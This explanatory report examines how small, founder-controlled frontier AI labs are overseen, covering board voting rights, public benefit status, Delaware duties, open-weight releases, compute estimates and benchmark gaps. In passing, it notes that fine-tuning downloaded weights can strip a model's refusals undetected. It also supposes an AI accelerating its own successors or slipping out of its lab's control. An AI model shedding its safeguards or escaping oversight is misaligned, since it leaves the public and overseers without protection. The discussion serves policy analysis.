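# Safety oversight of small, founder-controlled AI labs near the frontier

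## Small frontier labs and the work an independent board would do

A small frontier lab is a company with roughly 20 to 500 staff that trains, or has the funding to train, its own general-purpose AI models at or near the level of the best available. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write text, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. The best-known developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ thousands of people, some of whom work only on safety. A small frontier lab has far fewer people to do this work. At least one such lab also has a founder who can reportedly outvote the rest of the board.

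Oversight of these labs depends on who, apart from the founders, can find out what a lab is doing, and who can make it change course. The worry is that a model near the frontier could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. That risk depends on what the model can do and little on how many people the lab employs.

Frontier labs can keep headcount low because most of the cost of training a model goes to chips. In late 2025, training a frontier-sized model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost was heading towards $1 billion, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. After the chipmaker Nvidia invested in the lab Safe Superintelligence (SSI), SSI co-founder Daniel Levy said, "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

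### The main examples

Three American labs fit the definition well. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded SSI in 2024. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind to start Reflection AI in 2024. Moonshot AI in Beijing and Mistral in Paris are the closest foreign counterparts, though Mistral may now exceed the upper limit.

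| Lab | Staff | Money raised | Who controls it | What it has released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | About 100 | About $2 billion in 2025, plus an undisclosed Nvidia investment in 2026 | Murati, who reportedly holds a deciding vote on the board | Inkling (July 2026) and smaller models since |
| SSI | Over 50 | About $7 billion | Led by Sutskever; voting terms not published | No known public model |
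| Reflection AI | About 230 | About $4.6 billion | Led by Laskin and Antonoglou; voting terms not published | Beam (October 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | A few hundred | Well over $1 billion | Led by its founder, Yang Zhilin | The Kimi models, including K3 |
| Mistral | Several hundred or more | More than €2.5 billion | Led by its three founders | A long series of models, many of them downloadable |

Some of these figures are uncertain. Those for SSI come from Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), which put Nvidia's share of the $7 billion at about $5 billion. Neither company has disclosed the sum. SSI's earlier rounds raised $1 billion and $2 billion, according to *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The three amounts add up to about $8 billion, so either the total is too low or Nvidia's share is too high. Globes also reported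 a rumour in August that SSI's first model was days away, but no launch seems to have followed.

Reflection's numbers are better supported. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives about 230 staff, up from roughly 60 in the autumn of 2025, and the funding rounds listed by the newsletter Turing Post (2026) add up to nearly the same $4.6 billion. Thinking Machines may soon have much more money. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that the company was in talks in September to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* put the valuation under discussion at $40 billion or more.

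The column on control has the least information, but it matters most for oversight. A chief executive who runs a company day to day may not have enough votes to decide every dispute. Outsiders can't tell whether the chief executives of SSI and Reflection do.

### Boards, independent directors and public benefit corporations

A board of directors is a small group, usually elected by the shareholders, that oversees a company's management. It hires and fires the chief executive and approves the budget, new share issues and the largest contracts. Its members owe the company legal duties of care and loyalty. They typically meet a few times a year and get most of their information about the company from the managers they are supposed to supervise.

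On a young startup's board, the founders take some seats, the big investors take others, and sometimes there is an outsider too. An independent director is a board member who is not a founder, employee or investor of the company and does not depend on any of them. The last condition matters because a director can meet the others and still depend on a founder. For example, a founder might appoint a respected professor who has no shares and no job at the company, but whom the founder can remove at any time by a single vote. The professor would appear independent but would probably be cautious about opposing the founder.

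Investors don't qualify either, even when they are tough on management. Nvidia has invested in all three American labs in the table, and all three train or plan to train on its chips, so a director from Nvidia would have a commercial reason to favour larger training runs. Investors can also press a lab to move faster. Globes reported an estimate that some of SSI's backers were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

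That pressure is the best argument for leaving founders in charge. SSI's founders promised in 2024 that their business model would insulate safety from short-term commercial pressure, and a founder with enough votes can tell impatient investors to wait. But those votes protect whatever the founder wants, even if the founder becomes less careful or is wrong about a model.

Some labs point to their legal form instead. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Thinking Machines is one. Discovery Loop, former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's new company, is another, with 43 staff and $1.2 billion in seed money, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news feed relaying the Financial Times.

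In Delaware, where most American startups incorporate, directors of a public benefit corporation may turn down profit for the sake of its stated purpose without breaching their duty to shareholders. But only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against that purpose, and in a private company they need at least 2% of the shares between them to do so. The public, which is supposed to benefit, cannot sue. Public benefit status also does not require any independent directors. Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, reported that Murati argued in June that AI has too few structural checks. A public benefit charter gives a well-meaning board some useful room to act, but it is a weak check on a founder who controls the board.

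### Open weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. Most leading models stay on the developer's own servers. Customers send a prompt through an interface (an API) and get an answer (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). A developer that releases open weights publishes the file itself, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify.

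If a model on the developer's servers turns out to give good instructions for making a pathogen, the developer can retrain it, filter its answers, ban the user or shut it down the same day. If the weights are open, the developer can delete the original file and publish a safer version, but every copy that people have already downloaded will keep working. Users can also retrain their copies, a process called fine-tuning, which can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests without the developer being able to detect it.

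Reflection has little legal power to withdraw Beam because it released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright grant is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms. In practice, few people own the hardware to run a model with about 500 billion parameters. Most will use Beam through a cloud company, which could stop offering it, but that would do little to stop someone with bad intentions and a decent budget.

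Reflection holds that openness makes models safer because more researchers can find weaknesses and improve the safeguards. This argument has some merit, since anyone can now test Beam, while nobody outside a small circle can test whatever SSI has built. But Turing Post notes that Reflection withheld its complete pretraining data and its training pipeline, so outsiders can examine the finished model without seeing all of how the company made it. Outsiders also can't examine the weights until they are released, when it is too late to hold them back.

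### Four jobs of oversight

Take a director of a lab like Reflection in the days before it publishes a model's weights. What would a useful one actually do?

An independent director's first task is to review the safety evidence. This requires the results of the safety tests, a list of the tests that nobody ran, and enough time to read both before the release date. Benchmark scores are no substitute, because they measure how well the model does its work.

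An independent board would also challenge the decision by raising objections that management has to answer. A director could ask why the company should publish the weights now instead of first offering the model on its own servers for three months, and how many of the model's refusals survive a day of fine-tuning. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Reflection shipped tools with Beam for measuring how customisation changes the model's guardrails. A director could ask to see the company's own results from those tools before it releases the weights. Management may reply that the weights of equally capable Chinese models are already online, so one more release changes little. That may well be true, and a director should have the means to check it.

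Stopping a release is harder, because it takes power as well as knowledge. On an ordinary board, a majority can order a delay. Where a founder holds the deciding vote, independent directors can argue, record their dissent in the minutes and resign, but the founder can still release the weights on schedule.

The last job is holding people accountable for the decision afterwards. If the model turns out to help with an attack, somebody needs the authority to find out who knew what, and then to dismiss people, sue them, fine the company or publish the findings. For open weights, this can't repair anything, but it can improve the next decision. Executives who expect hard questions later also tend to be more careful now.

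Someone can easily be in a position to do one of these four jobs but not the others. An engineer at the lab may see everything it does but have no power to stop it. The company that rents out the chips could shut them off without knowing what is running on them, and a court may have all the authority it needs, but only two years after the event. An independent board is attractive because it can, at least in principle, do all four jobs, so it is fair to judge any substitute for a board against the same four.

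### Six moments when a check can act

Timing matters about as much as power. Reflection's year gives a convenient set of dates.

SSI reportedly raised $2.5 billion in the spring. A lab that needs money will accept conditions it would refuse later, and it may also let investors see its research. Nvidia got a rare look at SSI's research before investing in July, according to IT之家. The public never had that access, and possibly most of SSI's own shareholders didn't either.

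Reflection turned to **buying compute** in June, when it signed a deal worth up to $6.3 billion for access to Nvidia chips at a SpaceX data centre. Turing Post reports that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. These terms let the supplier cut off Reflection's access, but not quickly. Deutscher estimates that training Beam took two months in total on several thousand chips, so if the supplier gave notice on the first day of a similar run, the run would finish before the notice period ended.

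**Training** is when a lab first learns what it has made. Halting a run is technically ordinary. Reflection, for example, built a system that detects certain data errors, returns the run to an earlier stage and continues from there. But an outsider cannot see the run at this point and usually has no right to ask about it.

**Use inside the lab** begins when staff use the new model to write code or run experiments, often well before the public hears of it. A check at release is reasonable for Reflection, but it might never happen at SSI, which has said it means to go straight for superintelligence, meaning AI that can do everything people can do and more. It would fit SSI's plan to have powerful internal models for a year without releasing a product.

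Reflection unveiled Beam in early access on October 5 and put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on October 16. Until then, anyone with the authority could still have kept the weights private. The federal government seemed unlikely to do so, since the White House had finalised an exemption for American open-weight models from pre-release security reviews in August, according to FutureSearch.

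**After an incident**, a lab that runs its model on its own servers can still fix or withdraw it, while a lab that has published the weights can mainly change what it does next. That could still matter for Reflection, because it reportedly plans a larger version of its model for early 2027.

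## How close small labs come to the frontier

Small frontier labs are a safety concern only if a hundred or so people can train a model capable enough to be dangerous. Thinking Machines is the best public test of whether they can, because it has published the size, amount of training data and scores of a model it trained from scratch.

That model, Inkling, came out on July 15, 2026. It is a mixture of experts, a network with many separate blocks and a built-in router that picks a few for each piece of input. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) puts the training data at 45 trillion tokens. A token is a short word, part of a longer one, or a comparable piece of an image, sound or video.

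Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling with eight rivals. Here are five of the tests, with the best open-weight rival and the best closed rival on each.

| Test | Inkling | Best open rival | Best closed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 77.6% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 80.6% | Claude Fable 5, 95.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder bugs) | 54.3% | GLM 5.2, 62.1% | Claude Fable 5, 80.0% |
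| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 63.8% | GLM 5.2, 82.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 89.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, text only) | 29.7% | GLM 5.2, 40.1% | Claude Fable 5, 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.2% | Kimi K2.6, 91.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.1% |

Inkling trailed on every row, and the open models ahead of it were all Chinese. The gap looks small on the science questions, where every model scores near the maximum, but on SWE-bench Verified Inkling failed more than four times as many tasks as Claude Fable 5. The lab acknowledged that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The only other American open model in the comparison was Nemotron 3 Ultra, from Nvidia, one of the largest companies in the world. Inkling beat it on all but one of the capability tests they shared.

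These tests measure how well a model does useful work. Much of the skill needed to repair software is also useful for attacking it, but nobody can tell how dangerous a model is from its coding score alone.

### The November models

Thinking Machines has improved quickly since July. On November 5 it launched Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, gave the model 31 points on a composite index of many benchmarks, up from 13 for the lab's previous small model. That score matched Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. The lab planned to publish the weights after outside safety tests, which would make Inkling 2 Small the highest-scoring open model from outside China.

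Inkling 2 Small did better than Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range Anthropic model running at medium effort, at office work with spreadsheets and memos. But it did much worse on the latest version of Terminal-Bench, scoring 13% to Sonnet's 30%.

The newest Chinese open models are still a little ahead on most coding tests. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat Inkling 2 Small by 28.5% to 25.4% on one demanding coding benchmark and by 77.0% to 72.1% on another. The announcement also includes a rare direct comparison with the leading American labs. Each model had ten hours to speed up kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved an average of 63 of the 69 tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 60.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 60 and Inkling 2 Small 54.25.

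Moonshot has a few hundred staff, so its result is about the best evidence available that small labs can get near the frontier. However, it is only one test, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The test is also one that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work that needs judgment, because reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) works best where a program can check the answer. Labs behind the frontier can train on checkable tasks as easily as the leaders can, so their scores on those tasks may overstate their models' general ability.

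SWE-bench Verified gives a rough estimate of how far a lab like Thinking Machines is behind the frontier. Inkling 2 Small scored 82.2%, according to *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score in July's model card. On this test, the lab was at least four months behind OpenAI and still below the 95% that Claude Fable 5 had reached by July. The lag is probably longer on harder work, but it looks like months or about a year.

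### How much computing a model like Inkling takes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The standard estimate for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict its training data, is

C = 6 × active parameters × tokens.

The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, which makes two. To learn from the token, it must then work out how each parameter should change, and that takes about four more. For Inkling:

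6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The formula uses active parameters because the idle blocks do no arithmetic on a given token. Using all 975 billion parameters would give 2.6 × 10²⁶, about 24 times too high.

This figure is a decent estimate of the computing used for pretraining alone. It omits some smaller amounts, such as the extra arithmetic needed to relate distant parts of a long document. It also omits larger amounts used before and after the main run: failed runs and experiments, reinforcement learning, the models that grade answers during that stage, and the computing that other models used to produce training data.

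Those omissions used to matter less. The research group Epoch AI, writing with policy staff from Google DeepMind in October 2025, said that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Since then, reinforcement learning has grown much faster than pretraining, and it can buy a lot of ability for little computing. Epoch's example is GPT-4o and o1, a later OpenAI model that was probably built on it. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%, with extra training that probably took less than a tenth of the original pretraining compute. (o1 also thinks for longer before it answers, which accounts for part of the gain.)

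So 1.1 × 10²⁵ is a lower bound on Inkling's training compute, and the true total could be well above it. It is also a poor guide to what the lab can do next. By the same formula, Inkling 2 Small used less pretraining compute than Inkling unless the lab trained it on about 2.4 times as many tokens as Inkling. Yet it is a much better model, partly because of a large reinforcement learning run that the formula doesn't count.

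### Why followers can catch up

A lab that is catching up can start with designs that others have already developed. Inkling's router sends each token to 6 of 256 expert blocks, plus two that are always on, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek described a similar layout in 2024. Anyone can now download Inkling and copy its structure. Just knowing that an approach works helps a lot, because a lab with little computing power can't test many that fail.

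Training on data from other models is another shortcut. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher", which takes far less computing than learning the same things from raw text. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance using about 3% of the training compute. A looser method is to have a strong model write training text, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's GPT-4o for its phi-4 model.

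Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) shows how quickly a small model can catch up with a larger one from the same company. Inkling-Small has 12 billion active parameters to Inkling's 41 billion, and the lab trained it partly with Inkling as the teacher. Two weeks after Inkling's release, Inkling-Small had surpassed it on reasoning and coding, though it still had less factual knowledge. Training on a rival's model is harder, because the owner of a closed model can forbid it in the terms of service and cut off customers who seem to be doing it. The *Inkling Model Card* lists synthetic data among the model's sources without naming the models that produced it.

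AI can also do some of the research work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026. A lab with 100 engineers can rent much the same help and may gain more from it than a lab with thousands. It is less clear how much this speeds up progress overall. The closest outside look is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Newsroom America, METR suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other people can't check the reasoning. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

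The last advantage is algorithmic efficiency, meaning that better methods get the same ability from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never faced the same tests. They estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs 10²⁶ operations today would cost:

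- about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year (10²⁶ ÷ 6)
- about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years (10²⁶ ÷ 36)

A lab that could afford only Inkling's pretraining run could match today's 10²⁶ model in about 15 months, or about seven if it also tripled its computing. These estimates depend heavily on the yearly rate of gain. If the gain is threefold, the 15 months become two years.

The calculation also assumes that followers learn the new methods, but leaders keep many of theirs secret. In addition, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, a design reduces the compute needed by 10% at 10²⁰ operations and by 75% at 10²⁵. A lab working near 10²⁵ would get most of such a gain, while a university group might get almost none. This is a reason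 to expect a few dozen well-funded followers rather than thousands.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said these included some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing involved, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

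10²⁶ operations is only about nine times the estimate for Inkling, and some of Anthropic's models used considerably less. A well-funded small lab can buy nine times Inkling's computing, but it probably can't buy the methods Anthropic uses to get so much more out of each operation. McCandlish said Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than its competitors'. The disclosure therefore suggests that small labs trail the frontier less in money and more in skill than it had seemed, and engineers who change jobs can quickly bring that skill to another lab.

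That claim covers only most models, and the exceptions may be the ones that matter most. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov thought that the Fable models were probably over the line. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods discovered since then have reduced the compute needed by a factor of three. If so, a follower using all the newest methods would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. These are an outsider's guesses, but they give reason to doubt that anyone with Inkling's budget could build a Fable model right away.

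### The case for worrying mostly about the leaders

Many people think small labs matter little, and they have good arguments. The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a good model, because researchers first test many ideas, and each test needs chips. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work about 1.6 times faster but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, partly because compute for experiments is a separate constraint. That estimate is lower than METR's, but the constraint exists in either case, and it affects small labs most.

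Small labs spend far less than Anthropic. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Part of that went to serving customers, but the total is still more than SSI has reportedly raised since it was founded. At that rate, Anthropic spends $2 billion, the amount Thinking Machines raised in 2025, in under three weeks.

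Small labs can still find chips to rent, for now. Epoch AI estimated that the top developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. *Dylan Patel* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), an interview with the chip-industry analyst, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI could outbid everyone else by 2028 because they earn more from each chip. A lab with little revenue would then depend on investors willing to keep paying higher prices. If those investors stopped funding it, the lab would stop advancing, but people could still use any weights it had already published.

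Public scores also understate the leaders' advantage. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's December charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the November model is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November. A lab that catches up with the leaders' released models may therefore still be a generation behind the ones they use internally.

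The best argument is that a follower adds less risk than a leader. By the time a small lab reaches some capability, people have had months to learn about it. Security teams have used the leaders' models to find and fix flaws, and governments have had some warning. Capable Chinese models can also already be downloaded, so another model offering the same help may add little risk. Thinking Machines made roughly this last point when it released Inkling.

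This is right about many ordinary releases, but it can fail when a follower publishes weights that match a leader's closed model. The follower may be the first to offer that ability without the controls a developer has on its own servers, so the right comparison is with what people could already *download*. Even that comparison can mislead over time if each lab justifies its release by pointing to the previous one.

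Small labs behind the frontier would also matter more if the leaders slowed down. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that labs stop at common limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If only the biggest labs stopped, a small lab that kept going would gain on them and could overtake them if the pause lasted long enough. Anyone who wants the leaders to be able to pause therefore has a reason to care about the labs a year behind them.

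### Being first and being good enough

Whether a year's lag is reassuring depends on the danger. Some risks come mainly from the leading lab. An AI that can greatly speed up the design of its own successors is most worrying in the first lab to build one, because nobody has seen such a system before and no stronger AI exists to help contain it. The risk that a company uses its AI to gain power over its rivals or its government is also greatest when no one else has a comparable system. A lab that reaches the same capabilities a year later may still lose control of its model, but the world will be better prepared.

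Other risks depend only on whether a model reaches a fixed level of capability. If a model can guide someone with modest training through making a pathogen, it doesn't matter that three better models exist. Human immunity doesn't improve as models do. Vaccines, screening of DNA orders and disease surveillance can be improved, but that takes years, and the cost of a capability falls sixfold each year, which leaves little time. A lab behind the frontier is therefore about as dangerous here as the leader was when it reached the same level, and more dangerous if it publishes its model's weights.

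Cyberattacks fall somewhere between the two. A model a year behind the frontier will find fewer vulnerabilities in systems that better models have already helped to patch. It would still be effective against the many hospitals and small towns that haven't installed the patches.

On present evidence, Thinking Machines and Reflection are in the second group, where the question is whether they are good enough to be dangerous. The November scores suggest that this deserves a serious test at each release. Moonshot is closer to the frontier. SSI differs from the others because it aims to be first and has released nothing that would show how close it is. Its budget makes success unlikely, but Sutskever is betting on a better idea rather than more computing power. If he is right, outsiders may have no earlier model from the lab to help them judge what it has built.

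## How founders keep control of a lab

Founders usually lose control of a company gradually, by selling parts of it to pay for staff and equipment. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms ordinarily ask for board seats as well as shares, often end up with most of the votes, and can then replace the chief executive. One of its examples is NetScaler, a networking startup whose founder ended up with 3% of the company while Sequoia, a venture firm, held 60%.

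A founder can keep control through extra votes per share, extra votes on the board, the right to choose directors, or agreements with other shareholders. Thinking Machines reportedly uses at least the first two. The Information first reported the terms in spring 2025, citing documents given to potential investors in the lab's $2 billion funding round. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) gives the fullest account of them. The lab declined to comment, and its lead investor, Andreessen Horowitz, didn't respond. Outsiders therefore know the terms only from press reports, and the terms may have changed before the round closed that July.

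### Shares with a hundred votes

The founding team's shares reportedly carry 100 votes each, while an ordinary share carries one. Suppose the founders own a fraction x of the company and everyone else owns the remaining 1 − x. The founders have a majority when

100x > 1 − x, which means x > 1/101, or about 0.99%.

A founding team could therefore sell 99% of the company and still outvote all the buyers combined. With N votes per founder share, founders keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than 1/(N + 1) of the company. The last column of this table assumes that the founders start with 60% of the company and that each funding round reduces their stake by a fifth.

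| Votes per founder share | Stake needed for a majority | Round in which founders lose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just over 50% | 1st |
| 10 | About 9.1% | 9th |
| 100 | About 0.99% | 19th |

A startup is unlikely to raise money nineteen times. If the shares of NetScaler's founder had carried 100 votes each and all other shares one, the founder would have kept about 76% of the votes while owning 3% of the company.

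Even shares with ten votes each can be enough to keep a founder in control. Open MIC, a group that campaigns on shareholder rights in technology, argues against such shares in AI companies in its *Investor Brief*. The brief's main example is SpaceX, which warned investors before its public offering that nobody could remove Elon Musk as chief executive without his consent.

At Thinking Machines, though, the 100-vote shares belong to a group of founders. The shares protect the group from the investors but don't protect Murati from the other founders. If the founding team owned 30% of the company, with Murati holding 12% and the others 18%, she would have 1,200 votes for every 1,800 of theirs, and they could outvote her by voting together.

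Departures can change this. In January 2026, three members of the founding team left for OpenAI, as Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune. Some company charters turn a founder's special shares into ordinary ones when the founder leaves. If founders with 10% of the imaginary company left on those terms, Murati would have 1,200 of 2,080 votes, or 58%, and would control the company without buying any shares.

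### A board vote that always wins

Delaware law lets a company's charter give one director more votes than another. Murati reportedly has one more vote than all the other directors combined. With four other directors, she would have five votes out of nine, and she would keep her majority however many directors investors added.

Greg Sands, an investor Garfinkle interviewed, called the arrangement a "governance innovation". Investors tend to gain board seats as a company raises money, until they hold a majority, but the weighted vote makes that majority irrelevant. In a follow-up, The Information reported that the weighted vote covers decisions including whether to accept a takeover offer, whether to fire executives and how much to pay them. Lawyers told the publication this much control was unprecedented, but Sands had recently seen similar terms at a defence AI startup.

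An independent director at Thinking Machines could still insist on seeing the safety results and on discussing them before a formal board decision. Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for any purpose related to the job, and it lets a board act without a meeting only if every director agrees in writing. But management may not need a board decision to publish a model.

Investors disagree about how much is lost. Nnamdi Okike, another of Garfinkle's interviewees, said that such a vote defeats a board's main purpose, which is to govern major decisions. Justin Stevens replied, in effect, that these terms sometimes just formalize the control a founder already has. Stevens is probably right about most decisions at a young company. But votes matter in the rare case when everyone else on the board thinks the founder is making a serious mistake, and at a lab that disagreement could come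 just before it publishes a model's weights.

### Choosing directors and making side agreements

A startup's charter usually specifies which shareholders elect which directors. The founders might elect two, for example, and the investors one. Shareholders who can elect a director can generally also remove that director without giving a reason.

A founder has reason to want both a weighted board vote and super-voting shares. The weighted vote is useful only while she is on the board, and super-voting shares prevent other shareholders from removing her. The shares can also be enough on their own, since majority shareholders in Delaware can usually replace directors by signing a document, without calling a meeting. A founder who controls enough seats that way has little need for a weighted vote.

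Shareholders can also make private agreements about their votes. In a voting agreement, they promise to support certain people for the board. In a proxy, one shareholder lets another cast their votes. For instance, if the other founders gave Murati their proxies, she would gain the control over shareholder votes that she otherwise lacks.

A company can also promise a founder by contract that its board won't act without the founder's consent. In 2024 a Delaware court struck down a sweeping agreement of this kind at the investment bank Moelis, ruling that it took away too much of the board's authority. Within months, the state legislature changed the law to allow such contracts.

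A Delaware company that gives some shares or directors extra votes has to say so in its charter, and anyone can order a copy of the charter from the state. In principle, a journalist could check part of what the press has reported about Thinking Machines this way. But a charter doesn't show who owns the shares, and side agreements can stay private. Complete disclosure would have to cover the charter, share ownership and any side agreements.

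### What the law still requires of a controlling founder

Control doesn't free a founder from legal duties. Assuming Thinking Machines is a Delaware company, Murati owes it duties of care and loyalty as a director. This means she must make decisions with adequate information and act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for private gain. Courts are very reluctant to second-guess a decision that meets these standards, even if it turns out badly. Most charters also protect directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

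Of directors' legal duties, the duty to monitor risks comes closest to a safety rule. It is called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company of that name. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about the company's central risks, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim go ahead against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety.

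A lab whose directors have never asked for the results of dangerous-capability tests would look a lot like Blue Bell. Since 2023, Delaware courts have applied the duty to executives too, so Murati would have it both as a director and as chief executive. But shareholders who sue must show bad faith, which is hard. A board that reads a short safety report before each release has probably done enough to avoid liability, even if the tests were poor. Courts also apply the duty more readily to lawbreaking than to risky business decisions, so it is weaker where no law specifies what a lab must test.

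Delaware loosened its legal limits on controlling shareholders in March 2025. Suppose a founder who controls a lab also owns a data centre and rents its chips to the lab. Previously, the founder needed approval from both the independent directors and the other shareholders to be confident that a court would defer to the deal. Now either approval is enough for most deals, though buying out the other shareholders still requires both. The law also protects controlling shareholders from damages for carelessness and limits the internal records that shareholders can demand, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

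These changes weaken protection against self-dealing more than they affect safety. Publishing a dangerous model usually doesn't involve a private deal between the founder and the company, so the stricter old rules wouldn't have covered it. The limit on records probably does more harm, because shareholders need evidence to prove that a board ignored a warning.

Public benefit status does little to constrain a founder. Directors satisfy their duty to balance profit against the stated purpose if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a choice that some sensible person could approve. A founder who read the test results and decided that openness was worth the risk would almost certainly meet that standard.

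Shareholders who think the founding team has neglected the public benefit would struggle to gather the 2% of shares they need to sue. At Thinking Machines' $12 billion valuation, 2% was worth about $240 million if all shares had equal value. At the $40 billion now under discussion, it would be $800 million. The Albanian government invested $10 million in the lab in 2025 for a stake of roughly 0.08%, so it would need many other shareholders to join it. The threshold is based on shares, not votes, so an ordinary shareholder with 1% of the company couldn't sue alone, even though the founding team could control the company with the same stake.

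Founders and major investors hold most of the large stakes, and they have the least reason to complain that a release came too soon. Going public would help, because shareholders in a listed company can sue if they hold 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

### Why injured outsiders can rarely use these rules

Suppose criminals download a lab's model, remove its safeguards and use it to shut down a hospital's computers. Even if the hospital can show that the lab's directors ignored a clear warning, it can't sue them for failing to monitor the risk, because they owed that duty to the company and its shareholders.

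After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people, Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for ignoring airplane safety. The directors agreed in 2021 to settle for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing because the company was legally the victim, and the passengers' families had to bring separate claims.

Buying shares afterwards wouldn't help the hospital, even if a private lab were willing to sell them, because shareholders who sue on a company's behalf generally must have owned their shares when the wrong happened. If the hospital won an ordinary negligence case and the lab couldn't pay, the hospital might be able to sue the directors as a creditor of the insolvent company, but any money would go to the company for all its creditors to share.

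A public official could in theory act for these people. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, but that Delaware's can't. This claim warrants some caution because the institute relies partly on press reports for it. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers. But closing a company is a drastic remedy, and it wouldn't recall any weights the company had already published.

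### The case for founder control

The safety argument for letting founders keep all this power is that they can refuse investors who want a faster release, so the lab doesn't have to drop evaluations to meet a deadline. SSI is the best example of a lab that says it wants to be free of that pressure. When the company launched, its founders wrote that its team, investors and business model were aligned behind a single goal (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever said that safe superintelligence would be its first product and that it would do nothing else until then, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. The technology site i-SCOOP interprets this to mean that SSI regards commercial deadlines themselves as a safety risk.

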